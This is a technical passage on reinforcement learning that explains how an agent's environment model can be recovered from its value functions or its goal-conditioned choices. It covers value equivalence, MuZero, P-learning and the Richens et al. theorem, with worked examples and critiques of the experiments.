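Value-equivalent models, as mentioned earlier, yield the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, the update T_π v is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted average of v at the next state:

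(T_π v)(s) = expected value of r(s,a) + γ v(s′)

In the example, suppose π chooses action a, and v is 10 at x, 6 at y and 2 at z. Every model with a permitted value of t then gives 5.4, so all of these models are value equivalent for this π and v. If v were 4 at z, a model that leads to x or z with equal probability would give 6.3, while one that always leads to y would still give 5.4, so the two would not be equivalent. Each added policy or function can rule out more models, and with enough of them only the true model remains.

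The set of policies also matters. If it contains only one deterministic policy, that policy's state values don't constrain the other actions in each state, so equivalent models can disagree completely about what those actions do. An action is constrained in a given state only if at least one policy in the set takes it there.

Grimm and colleagues tested whether training for value equivalence helps an agent whose model is too simple to capture the whole environment. They collected transitions with random actions, trained some models to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to give correct Bellman updates, and then used each model to find a policy. On two small tasks, navigating four rooms and catching a falling object, the models trained on Bellman updates led to better policies, especially when model complexity was tightly limited. These models also did better on balancing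 a pole on a cart, where the models were neural networks. A model can therefore be worse at predicting transitions but better for choosing actions, so getting values right is weak evidence that a model gets the transitions right.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) restricts the functions to actual value functions. It calls a model proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value function in the model as in the environment. Even when the set includes every possible policy, more than one model can qualify.

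This freedom comes partly from features of the state that never affect values. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a television on the wall. If the picture doesn't affect the robot's rewards or movements, a model can let it change in any way and still give every policy the correct value. Grimm and colleagues prove that any optimal policy in such a model is also optimal in the real environment, so an agent could plan perfectly with a model that is wrong about everything on the screen. An observer who knows the values of all policies under one reward may therefore still be unable to determine parts of the dynamics.

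### MuZero's model in practice

MuZero, a DeepMind program, applies this idea on a large scale. Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). It has three learned parts. The first converts observations into a latent state, a list of numbers inside the program. The second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The third produces a value and a policy from any latent state. To choose a move, MuZero searches through sequences of actions using these latent states and never predicts an image or a board.

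During training, MuZero takes a stretch of real experience and runs its model through the same actions for several steps. At each step, the loss pushes the predicted reward towards the real one, the predicted policy towards the choices that the search favoured, and the predicted value towards the rewards that followed plus a later estimate from the search. The loss does not require a latent state to describe what the agent will see next. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero is in effect learning a value-equivalent model, and their 2021 paper shows that, under mild assumptions, a low enough loss would guarantee that the model is proper value equivalent.

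He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether this happens. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (a pole-balancing task), 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then ran each learned model through a sequence of actions, added up the discounted rewards it predicted, and compared that sum with the true sum.

The models' predictions were almost perfect over short horizons for the policy that had collected the training data. The errors grew with each step, even though the tests never went beyond the 5 or 10 steps used in training. By this measure, the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the agents' own behaviour.

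The models were even less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. He et al. checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error in the rewards predicted for it. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot identify a better policy if the model predicts its rewards wrongly.

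The planning experiments confirmed that limit. MuZero normally uses its learned policy to direct the search towards promising actions and its value network to score the positions it reaches. To isolate the model's contribution, He and colleagues replaced the value network with random play inside the model, and in some runs they also removed the policy's guidance. Without that guidance, the search had some success in Cart Pole, though much less than the same search with the true dynamics, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, planning improved on the learned policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

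He et al. conclude that the learned policy also protects the search by keeping it to actions for which the model is fairly accurate. They suggest that MuZero may succeed less because it plans with an accurate model than because the model gives it an additional way to compute values and policies. This is speculation, but it fits the finding that MuZero as a whole plays well while a search that relies on its model alone does badly.

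The experiments can't show how much of the problem comes from training on values. Any model tends to be less accurate for actions that are rare in its training data, and He and colleagues didn't train a matching model to predict observations. They suspect that such a model might generalize better when data is scarce, because each observation provides a more detailed training signal than a few numbers about reward, value and policy. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, also uses observations as a training signal. According to *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024), it adds a penalty for the squared difference between the latent state the model predicts and the one it computes from the next real observation.

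## What value functions for many goals reveal

In the three-state example, one goal left the observer with a range of answers. Action a can lead to x, y or z, which are worth 10, 6 and 2, and its value of 5.4 shows only that x and z are equally likely. Now suppose the agent has also learned values for a second goal, under which x is worth 0, y is worth 10 and z is worth 0. The action again gives no immediate reward, and its value for the new goal also happens to be 5.4. The second Bellman equation is

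5.4 = 0.9 (0·p_x + 10·p_y + 0·p_z)

so p_y = 0.6. Since x and z are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.2. Neither goal's values would have been enough on their own.

A new goal changes the rewards and values but not the dynamics, so it gives the observer another equation in the same unknowns. Goal-conditioned agents take the goal as an extra input, so one network represents a value function for each goal and supplies many such equations.

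### Goals as test functions

Letcher and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. For each goal g, the worth of arriving in a state s′ is again the reward for entering it plus its discounted value:

M(s′,g) = r(s′,g) + γV(s′,g)

The value of an action is the average of M over the possible next states. If M is a table with one row per goal and one column per state, the equations for all the goals fit on one line:

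M P(s,a) = Q(s,a)

Here P(s,a) is the list of unknown probabilities, one per state, and Q(s,a) is the list of the action's values, one per goal. The observer can calculate M from the agent's values and the known rewards, and M is the same for every state and action.

Each row of M acts as a test function that assigns a known number to every state, and Q gives the average of those numbers under the unknown distribution. Enough different averages determine the distribution completely, though a single one constrains it only slightly.

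The simplest set of goals has one for each state, with a reward of 1 for entering that state and 0 otherwise. If the discount factor were 0, only the next step would count, and Q(s,a,g) would be the probability that action a leads from s to g, so the table of action values would be the transition table. With a larger discount factor, later visits also contribute to the values, and solving the Bellman equations for the transition probabilities removes that contribution.

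There are now also at least as many equations as unknowns. On the five-by-five board from the first section, a single Q had 100 numbers, while P had 2,400 free probabilities. Action values for 25 goals contain 2,500 numbers.

But counting the goals isn't enough, because some are redundant. If the second goal in the example had made x, y and z worth 5, 3 and 1, its equation would have been the first one divided by two. A goal that made them worth 0, 4 and 8 would have reversed the agent's preferences but been just as useless. Each of these values is 10 minus the original one, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the new average is 10 minus the old one. The rank of M is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, any row that is a linear combination of the other remaining rows. If the rank equals the number of states, the equations have at most one solution.

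When the values contain errors, goals that are almost redundant make the estimated probabilities less accurate. Suppose the second goal had made the three states worth 5, 3.1 and 1. With exact values, the observer could still find the probabilities. But an error of 0.018 in the action's value for this goal would shift the estimated probability of x by 0.1, compared with only 0.001 if the goal made the states worth 0, 10 and 0. Letcher and colleagues prove a general bound on the error in the probabilities. The bound is proportional to the error in the values, multiplied by a factor that grows as M comes closer to losing rank.

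### How many goals are enough

Grimm and colleagues had already shown that it takes |A| suitably independent policies and |S| independent functions to rule out every value-equivalent model except the true one. Here |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states.

The number of independent policies multiplies the effect of each new independent function. On the 25-cell board with four actions, each new independent function lowers the upper bound on the number of undetermined quantities by 25 if the set contains one independent policy and by 100 if it contains four.

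In this result, someone can choose 25 convenient functions, but an agent's value functions depend on its rewards, its policies and the dynamics, so they might be redundant. Letcher and colleagues show that such redundancy almost never occurs in a finite environment with at least as many goals as states. They also don't need a separate policy for each action, because Q already has an entry for every action.

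Their theorem holds for almost all reward functions, as does the single-goal theorem for deterministic environments. A second version holds for any set of goals whose reward functions are independent. This covers rewards that people use, such as a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with one goal per state. When the reward functions are independent, M has full rank for any given policies at all but a finite number of discount factors. In one three-state environment with three particular policies, for example, M loses rank only when γ is exactly 1/√2, or about 0.71.

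Fewer goals suffice if each action can lead to only a few states, say at most N. If the observer knows which states these are, N − 1 goals are enough for almost all rewards, because the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 supplies the last equation. This is why the three-state example needed two goals. If the observer doesn't know which states are possible, 2N − 1 goals are enough. Two candidate distributions with N outcomes each can differ in up to 2N states, so telling every such pair apart takes 2N equations, one of which again comes from the probabilities adding up to 1.

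In a continuous space, no finite set of goals can include every state, so whether the goals determine the dynamics depends on how well they cover the space. Letcher and colleagues consider goals that give a reward of 1 within a distance σ of a target and end the episode there. If transitions are deterministic, such goals determine the dynamics when their targets fill the whole state space and a margin of width σ around it.

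The proof compares two different positions. Some goal region contains one but not the other. Arriving at the position inside the region is worth 1 immediately. From the position outside, the agent needs at least one more step, so arriving there is worth at most γ. The two positions therefore differ in value for at least one goal, so the observer can tell them apart.

Rewards that fall off along a bell curve give stronger results because they provide information about distance everywhere. A finite number of such goals can be enough when outcomes are certain, but in one construction that number grows so fast with the number of dimensions d that Letcher and colleagues call it impractical. Another result needs only 2d + 1 goals, but it requires very smooth value functions and a single policy for all goals. For continuous environments with uncertain outcomes, all their theorems require the same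 policy for every goal, whereas most goal-conditioned agents change their behavior with the goal.

### Why other policies and discount factors may not help

An observer with only one reward function might hope to get more equations from an agent that learns values for many policies, or for many discount factors, under that reward.

The three-state example shows how this can fail. Suppose x, y and z are states the agent can never leave, with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, their values are 10, 6 and 2, as before. With γ = 0.5, their values are 2, 1.2 and 0.4, which are in the same proportions, so the new equation again shows only that x and z are equally likely. Changing the policy doesn't help either, because nothing the agent does after arriving affects its rewards.

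Letcher and colleagues construct environments like this for every number of states from four upwards. For any single reward function, they show how to move probability between the permanent states without changing any action value, under any policy or discount factor. So no number of policies and discount factors guarantees recovery in general, though extra policies can help in other environments. On the first section's board, for example, the values under random movement distinguished cells that the optimal values didn't. In the example here, adding a second goal that gives reward only in y is enough to distinguish the possible dynamics. Under that goal, the three states have values of 0, 10 and 0.

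### The successor representation

If the agent follows one policy and learns that policy's values for every goal state, the observer can recover the dynamics with a short calculation. The calculation uses the successor representation, the subject of a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan. For each pair of states i and j, it gives the expected discounted number of visits to j by an agent that starts in i and follows a policy π. The starting state counts as a visit, later visits count less, and P^π again contains the probabilities of moving between states under π. Adding up the visits at each time step gives

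Ψ = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + … = (I − γP^π)⁻¹

Rearranging this gives the transition probabilities:

P^π = (I − Ψ⁻¹) / γ

For example, an agent might alternate between two states, A and B, with γ = 0.5. Starting in A, it visits A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a discounted total of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. Its discounted visits to B total 2/3. The rows of Ψ are therefore (4/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 4/3), and the rows of its inverse are (1, −1/2) and (−1/2, 1). The formula gives a probability of 0 for staying in either state and 1 for moving to the other.

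P^π averages over the policy's choices, so it doesn't yet show what each action does. Action values for every goal state fill that gap. If the reward is 1 for entering g, then Q(s,a,g) is the discounted number of visits to g after taking action a in s. Subtracting the visits that come later than the first step leaves the probability of arriving at once:

P(g|s,a) = Q(s,a,g) − γ Σ Q(s,a,j) P^π(g|j)

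where the sum runs over all states j. Every visit to g after the first step must follow a visit to some state j, and the sum counts exactly those visits.

The matrix M for this case is Ψ with its rows and columns exchanged, so it always has an inverse. Letcher and colleagues also prove a simpler error bound. If the errors in an action's values, added up over all goals, never exceed ε, and ε is below one half, the total error in its recovered probabilities is at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε). This condition is strict in a large environment because ε is a sum over goals. With 1,000 states, an error of 0.0005 per goal is enough to bring ε to one half.

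Such values predict which states the agent will visit, as did the extra training task that Le Lan and colleagues used, so it is unsurprising that they contain the dynamics. When every state has its own goal, saying that values encode dynamics is close to saying that predictions of future states do. It is more surprising when values for only a few goals encode the dynamics.

### P-learning, step by step

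Solving the equations directly is impractical when the states are continuous and the values come from a neural network. Letcher and colleagues' extraction method, P-learning, instead reverses the roles in Q-learning by keeping the values fixed and changing the model.

The program starts with a candidate model. It picks a state s, an action a and a goal g, and uses the model to generate a next state s′. It adds the known reward for s′ to the discounted value that the agent assigns to s′, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the squared difference between this total and the agent's Q(s,a,g). The program repeats this for many states, actions and goals without interacting with the real environment.

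If outcomes are uncertain, the program draws two independent next states from the candidate model at each step. The direction of the adjustment is the product of two averages over next states, and estimating both from the same sample would bias it. The model can generate a second sample directly, whereas in a real environment the program would have to return to exactly the same state to get one.

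With a table of probabilities instead of a neural network, the update is

P_new = P_old − α Mᵀ(M P_old − Q)

for each state and action, where α is the step size and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. If α is small enough, the table converges to

M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M) P₀

Here P₀ is the initial guess, and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which serves as an inverse even when M doesn't have one. The first term, M⁺Q, is the part of the answer that the agent's values determine. The second term is the part of the initial guess that doesn't affect any of the equations, so P-learning leaves it unchanged. When the rank of M equals the number of states, M⁺M = I and the second term vanishes.

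With only the first goal in the three-state example, M is the single row 9, 5.4, 1.8. If the initial guess gives x, y and z a probability of one third each, the predicted action value is exactly 5.4. This matches the agent's value, so the error is zero and P-learning returns the guess unchanged. The same happens if the initial guess is that the action always leads to y. Both guesses fit the agent's values perfectly but are wrong if the true probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

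The basic update doesn't ensure that its estimates are probabilities. If the initial guess is that the action always leads to x, the estimates converge to about 0.71, −0.17 and −0.06. Letcher and colleagues describe a variant that corrects this after every step.

They interpret the result as the agent's implicit world model, and suggest that a model consistent with the agent's values may be viewed as a possible belief of the agent. But they also prove that nearly any table of numbers, including one from a barely trained agent, gives an M of the highest possible rank. With at least as many goals as states, P-learning will therefore find exactly one best-fitting model for almost any Q, though not necessarily a sensible one. So evidence that an agent has learned anything about its environment has to come from the model's accuracy, not from the existence of a unique model.

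### Three versions of a gridworld

Letcher and colleagues tested extraction on FourRooms, a gridworld with 68 open cells and four moves. They trained agents with PQN, a variant of deep Q-learning, and with hindsight experience replay, which reuses stored experience as practice for other goals. They ran each test with ten random seeds. To judge an extracted model, they used it to plan for two goals that the agent had never trained on, then measured how well the resulting policies performed in the real environment. Both goals required reaching a target without entering "unsafe" cells.

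| Version | Effect of a move | Next cells the extraction method considers | Training goals | Return on unseen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One cell in the chosen direction | Any one of the 68 | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | Chosen direction half the time, otherwise a quarter-turn to either side | The current cell and its four neighbours | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Deterministic, except that four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | All 68, in any combination | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

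In the deterministic version, the extracted model had no errors. But the experimenters had subtracted a different random number from each cell's reward to break ties between values, so the result confirms the single-goal theorem only under the conditions it requires.

The windy version also fits the theory, which predicts that five possible next cells require four goals. The extraction method used the map to rule out the other 63 cells, so it had to recover only the probabilities of the remaining five from the agent's values.

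The teleporting version gives the best evidence that the information came from the agent, because the method considered all 68 cells and wasn't told which ones were neighbours. It also used only 20 goals, far fewer than the 68 for which the theorem offers a guarantee. Twenty may have been enough partly because most moves in this version have a single outcome, which takes fewer goals to identify. One of the two test goals was also easy, since it ended the episode whenever the agent entered a teleporting cell, and planning for it didn't require knowing where the teleports lead.

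The number of goals needed varies with the set-up. An undated poster from the same project, *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, describes a 68-state FourRooms test in which 40 goals gave a perfect model. With 35 goals, the plans were suboptimal, and with 30 they were dangerous.

### A robot arm and a car on a hill

The continuous experiments are more striking because they use far fewer goals than the theorems require. Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state consists of two joint angles, two angular velocities and the position of the fingertip, which the angles determine. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on four target positions for the fingertip, each one unit from the centre, and gave it a reward of 1 for coming within 0.2 of the target.

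The agent's action values were inaccurate, with a normalized mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. Q-learning trains the value of an action to agree with the value of the state that follows, and P-learning searches for a next state at which the two agree. P-learning can therefore find the right state even when both values are wrong by a similar proportion.

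Counting the unknowns also makes the number of goals less surprising. If outcomes are certain, the unknown is a single next state, which in Reacher has four independent coordinates, and four goals give four equations for them. These equations may have several solutions, but the solutions will usually be isolated points if the values for the four goals change in sufficiently different ways across the state space.

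The goals were defined only by the fingertip's position, but the extracted model also predicted the angular velocities. Velocity affects where the arm will go next and therefore how soon it can reach a position, so the values for position goals also depend on velocity.

Letcher and colleagues then used the model to plan for three new goals: a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and an angular velocity of 2 at both joints. All three plans achieved close to the best possible return. The planner was a separate program, so this doesn't show that the agent could have pursued these goals itself.

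They also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, using ten seeds for each. Networks with higher returns on the training goals yielded more accurate models. The rank correlation between return and model error was −0.98 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orderings), and the linear correlation was −0.82. A larger network may improve both the agent's behaviour and the consistency of its values, so the correlation doesn't show that an internal model caused the better behaviour.

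In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent trained on four target positions and another on four target velocities. The normalized error between the models extracted from the two agents was 0.00017, about 42 times smaller than the error of 0.0072 between those models and the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can contain similar models. They propose, as an informal hypothesis, that training on a few goals about some variables tends to produce an accurate model of all the variables that affect them.

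### How much comes from the agent

Some of the information in the extracted model comes from the extraction method rather than the agent. In the continuous experiments, the method is given the rewards, the state variables, and the fact that every action has one certain outcome. It also represents the next state as the current state plus a correction from a small, smooth neural network. The correction starts close to zero, so the model predicts almost no change before P-learning has used any of the agent's values.

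In many physical systems, predicting that the state won't change is accurate over one time step. MountainCar's position changes at each step by its velocity, which lies between −0.07 and 0.07, while positions range from −1.2 to 0.6. If all states are equally common, a model in which the car never moves has a mean squared error in position of about 0.0016. Dividing this by the variance of position, 0.27, gives a normalized error of about 0.006. The model extracted from the position-trained agent has a normalized error of 0.0067.

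The meaning of that figure depends on the normalization. If it is relative to the variation in the next state, the extracted model is no more accurate than one that predicts the car stands still. If it is relative to the variation in how far the state moves, the model accounts for more than 99% of the movement. The similarity between the two MountainCar models is ambiguous for the same reason, because two models that had both stayed near their shared starting point would also be much closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

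Other results show that the extracted models contain more than this starting point. Planning in the extracted MountainCar model worked for new goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a given speed. It would have failed in a model where the car never moves. The poster also reports an unnormalized error of 0.00013 for MountainCar with five goals. By the same rough calculation, a stationary model's error, averaged over position and velocity, would be about six times as large.

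The comparison of 42 Reacher networks also helps, because the extraction method was the same each time, so the differences in model accuracy must have come from the agents. But it doesn't show how much the best agents added. The correlation would still be strong if poor values pulled the model away from a good starting point and better values merely left it there.

Some of the success on new goals must come from the extraction method. For Reacher, P-learning sampled starting states with angular velocities between −1 and 1, but one of the new goals was a velocity of 2 at both joints. To plan for it, the model had to extrapolate beyond those states. A smooth network can do this well when the dynamics are simple, so its success there is little evidence of what the agent's values contain at high speeds.

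Letcher and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained agent or with a model that predicts no change. Both would be easy to add because P-learning took less than ten seconds per agent. To show that the trained agent's values encode the dynamics, the extracted model would have to beat the no-change prediction by a wide margin, and P-learning on an untrained agent would have to fail. Another useful test would be to fit the same small network directly to a few real transitions. If a dozen transitions were enough to match the extracted model, the agent's values would not need to contain much information to produce it.

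A stricter control experiment would change the environment. An experimenter could train one agent in ordinary MountainCar and another in a version with the left and right actions swapped, then apply the same extraction method to both. If the information comes from the agents, the model extracted from the second agent should also have the actions swapped. The three versions of FourRooms come close to this test, but the extraction method also changed between versions.

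Letcher and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They have not tested P-learning on very large finite environments, and they do not offer it as a substitute for learning a model directly. Their theory assumes that the agent observes the full state, which excludes many practical problems. It also requires action values, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn only a policy.

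## What a policy reveals

Many agents output only an action, without its value. Suppose that in state s, action a is worth 5.4 and action b is worth 5.0. A greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value, takes a. It would also take a if b were worth 1.8 or −50. An observer who sees only the choice learns that a is worth at least as much as b, but not how much either is worth.

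Environments with different dynamics can therefore share an optimal policy. In the three environments below, neither action gives an immediate reward, and γ is 0.9. States x, y and z are again worth 10, 6 and 2, and once the agent reaches one of them, it can never leave.

| Environment | Action a leads to | Action b leads to | Value of a | Value of b | Greedy choice | Softmax probability of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
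| E1 | y | y eight times in nine, otherwise z | 5.4 | 5.0 | a | 0.60 |
| E2 | y | z | 5.4 | 1.8 | a | 0.97 |
| E3 | x | y | 9.0 | 5.4 | a | 0.97 |

If the observer knew the values of x, y and z, the choice of a would show that a leads, on average, to states at least as good as those b leads to. This is an inequality, which is less informative than the equation an action value gives. The policy also doesn't supply the values of the next states. On the textbook's 25-cell board, a greedy policy lists one move per cell and fits in 50 bits, whereas Q has 100 numbers.

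### Soft policies keep the gaps between values

The last column of the table describes a softmax policy, which takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. Its probabilities are

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the policy favours higher values. The table uses τ = 1. An observer who knows τ can reverse the formula:

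Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = τ ln( π(a|s) / π(b|s) )

In E1 the probabilities are 0.599 and 0.401, and the logarithm of their ratio is 0.4, the difference between 5.4 and 5.0. The softmax policy therefore differs between E1 and E2, while the greedy policy is the same in both.

The policy doesn't distinguish E2 from E3, because the gap between action values is 3.6 in both. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the policy preserves the differences between values but not their level.

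Reading the gaps also becomes impractical when they are many times larger than the temperature. With τ = 0.1, the probability of b in E2 is less than one in a thousand trillion. The formula applies only if the agent computes its probabilities from action values in this way. A policy trained directly to maximize reward need not preserve the gaps, because always taking the best action earns the most reward.

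The difference matters when one network learns by copying another policy. The training targets include the gap of 0.4 if they are probabilities, but not if they are only the best actions.

### Measuring a probability with choices

A single choice gives only an inequality, but a series of inequalities can estimate a number, as when someone guesses a number by asking whether it is higher or lower. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to recover transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that accepts many different goals. Its method needs only the agent's first action for each goal, whereas the methods in the previous section needed the agent's action values.

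The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the full state and never randomizes. It is given goals rather than rewards. A goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, and the sequence's depth is the number of sub-goals in it. A composite goal offers a choice of sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

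The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at all composite goals up to some depth, meaning that its chance of success at each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Let p be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. To measure it, the observer gives the agent a goal with two options:

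- take action a now, then try action a in state s a total of n times, arriving in s′ **at most k** times;
- take action b now, then try action a in state s a total of n times, arriving in s′ **more than k** times.

The options start with different actions, so the agent's first action shows which option it has chosen. The agent can always return to s for another attempt, and there is no time limit, so the rest of the environment doesn't affect the best achievable chance of success. The number of arrivals in s′ follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and p.

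With n = 10 and p = 0.3, the chances are:

| k | At most k arrivals | More than k arrivals | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | more than 2 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | at most 3 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | at most 4 |

As the observer raises k, an optimal agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" at k = 3. The observer doesn't know p, but can infer from the switch that it lies between about 0.26 and 0.355. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts, n = 10, gives an estimate of 0.3. With 100 attempts, the switch would come at k = 30, which would narrow the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

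### How accurate the estimate is

An imperfect agent may choose the worse option when the two chances are close enough. In the example, an agent with δ = 0.1 must still switch at 3, because 0.383 is well below 90% of 0.617. If δ is 0.4, the agent may choose "at most 2", since 0.383 is slightly more than 60% of 0.617. It could then switch at 2, which would make the estimate 0.2.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error never exceeds

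√( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of attempts, which requires goals of depth 2n + 1. For an optimal agent and p = 0.3, this is 0.145 with 10 attempts and 0.0145 with 1,000. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

More attempts can compensate for any failure rate below 1. An agent with δ = 0.9 and 10,000 attempts has the same bound as an optimal agent with 1,000. Reaching even a tenth of the best possible success rate is still demanding when goals have 20,001 sub-goals.

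Estimates may miss rare transitions. If a transition's probability p is 0.001, the error bound for an optimal agent with 1,000 attempts is also about 0.001, so the estimate could be zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or imperfect performance don't have to learn every unlikely transition.

### Agents that look one step ahead

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider myopic agents, whose goals all require reaching some set of states at the next step. They prove that even an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no limits on any individual transition probability.

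Suppose such an agent chooses a over b when its goal is to be in x at the next step. We can infer that a is at least as likely as b to lead to x, but not how large either probability is. The chances could be 0.9 with a and 0.2 with b, or 0.002 and 0.001. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of p from 0 to 1.

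With γ = 0 and one goal per state, the same agent's action values are the transition probabilities. Replacing a myopic agent's values with greedy choices therefore discards these probabilities and leaves only their order.

Richens and colleagues take the theorem to mean that agents need a world model only when they pursue goals over several steps. But *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that one-step predictions can be enough if the agent has to compare them with a known chance. An agent that bets on whether an event will happen reveals only whether the event is more likely than not. If the agent instead chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, an observer can vary that chance and see where the agent switches. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error in the estimated probability is at most 0.05.

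The counting goals work for the same reason. Each value of k tests whether p is above or below a threshold the observer can calculate. Repeating the transition provides this known standard of comparison, which myopic goals lack.

### Testing the method on agents with a model

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. With the longest test goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least experience to 0.031 for those with the most.

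More experience also let the agents handle deeper goals. The error fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is now the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The theorem guaranteed nothing here, because every agent failed completely at some goals, which made δ equal to 1. In this environment, at least, a low average failure rate was enough for the error to fall as depth increased. Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem for average failure rates, in which the average error is at most a term that shrinks as 1/√n plus a multiple of the average failure rate.

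However, these agents were model-based, meaning each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them. The test shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one, but not that agents trained without a model acquire one.

The remaining error may come mostly from the agents' own models. Each of the 100 state-action pairs is observed about 100 times in 10,000 random steps. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the error in the recovered probabilities.

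### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize. The observer needs to know how likely the agent is to choose each option, and looks for the value of k at which the agent's preference changes. The failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time whatever p is, because the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1. Its failure rate is therefore never more than one half, but its choices reveal nothing about p. Below that limit, the error still shrinks as 1/√n, though the bound is somewhat larger. For an optimal agent, 1,000 attempts and p = 0.3, the bound is about 0.019 instead of 0.014.

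A second extension covers agents that cannot observe the full state, and it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach s and take action a there as often as the goal requires, without knowing it has done so. The agent needs knowledge only to choose its first action, when it must decide which count is more likely.

This extension depends on how the goals are defined. They refer to the true states, which the agent may be unable to recognize, and they have no time limit. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false, since random movement would no longer be optimal.

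The third extension uses simpler goals. With ten attempts, the two options in the original method together cover 1,024 sequences of arrivals and failures to arrive. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences: r arrivals in s′ in a row, or m failures in a row. If p is 0.3, the probability of one arrival is 0.3, of three failures in a row 0.343, and of four 0.240. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one arrival, but one arrival to four failures. Those two choices alone show that p is between about 0.276 and 0.318.

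Richens and colleagues used similar goals in their experiment but had weaker error bounds for them. Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the general 1/√n bound. The proof requires a policy that doesn't randomize and, for imperfect agents, again assumes a failure rate below one half.

### True dynamics and the agent's beliefs

The theorem lets an observer recover the environment's true dynamics because it measures competence in the real environment. Suppose the agent believes that p is 0.5 when it is actually 0.3. With ten attempts, it switches at k = 5, so the observer estimates p as 0.5. This error is consistent with the theorem because the false belief makes the agent much less competent. At k = 4, it chooses "more than 4", which has a 15% chance of success, over an option with an 85% chance. Its failure rate is therefore at least 0.82, which makes the error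 bound wide.

Richens and colleagues note that the same procedure can recover the agent's subjective model, meaning the dynamics it believes in. This requires assuming that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not they succeed in reality, and so it presupposes that the agent has a model. The same choices can therefore be evidence about the world or about the agent's beliefs, and an observer who hasn't measured the agent's success doesn't know which.

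In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) take any set of goals at which an agent performs poorly and construct a false transition model in which the same policy performs well. An observer who assumes the agent is competent, and looks for dynamics that make its behaviour sensible, may find that model instead of the true one.

They also object to using one failure rate for all goals. If a deterministic policy that looks only at the current state isn't optimal, then for any δ below 1 it falls short on some sufficiently deep goal. This suggests that a realistic agent's failure rate may be close to 1 because of a few goals it handles badly. The result doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth.

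Lu and colleagues therefore give a separate guarantee for each transition, which requires competence only on goals about that transition. If the agent chooses optimally on those goals, ten attempts give an error of at most 0.045. But their test for which transitions qualify uses the true value of p, or a good estimate of it, so an observer can use the method to check an agent's knowledge of already known dynamics but not to discover unknown ones.

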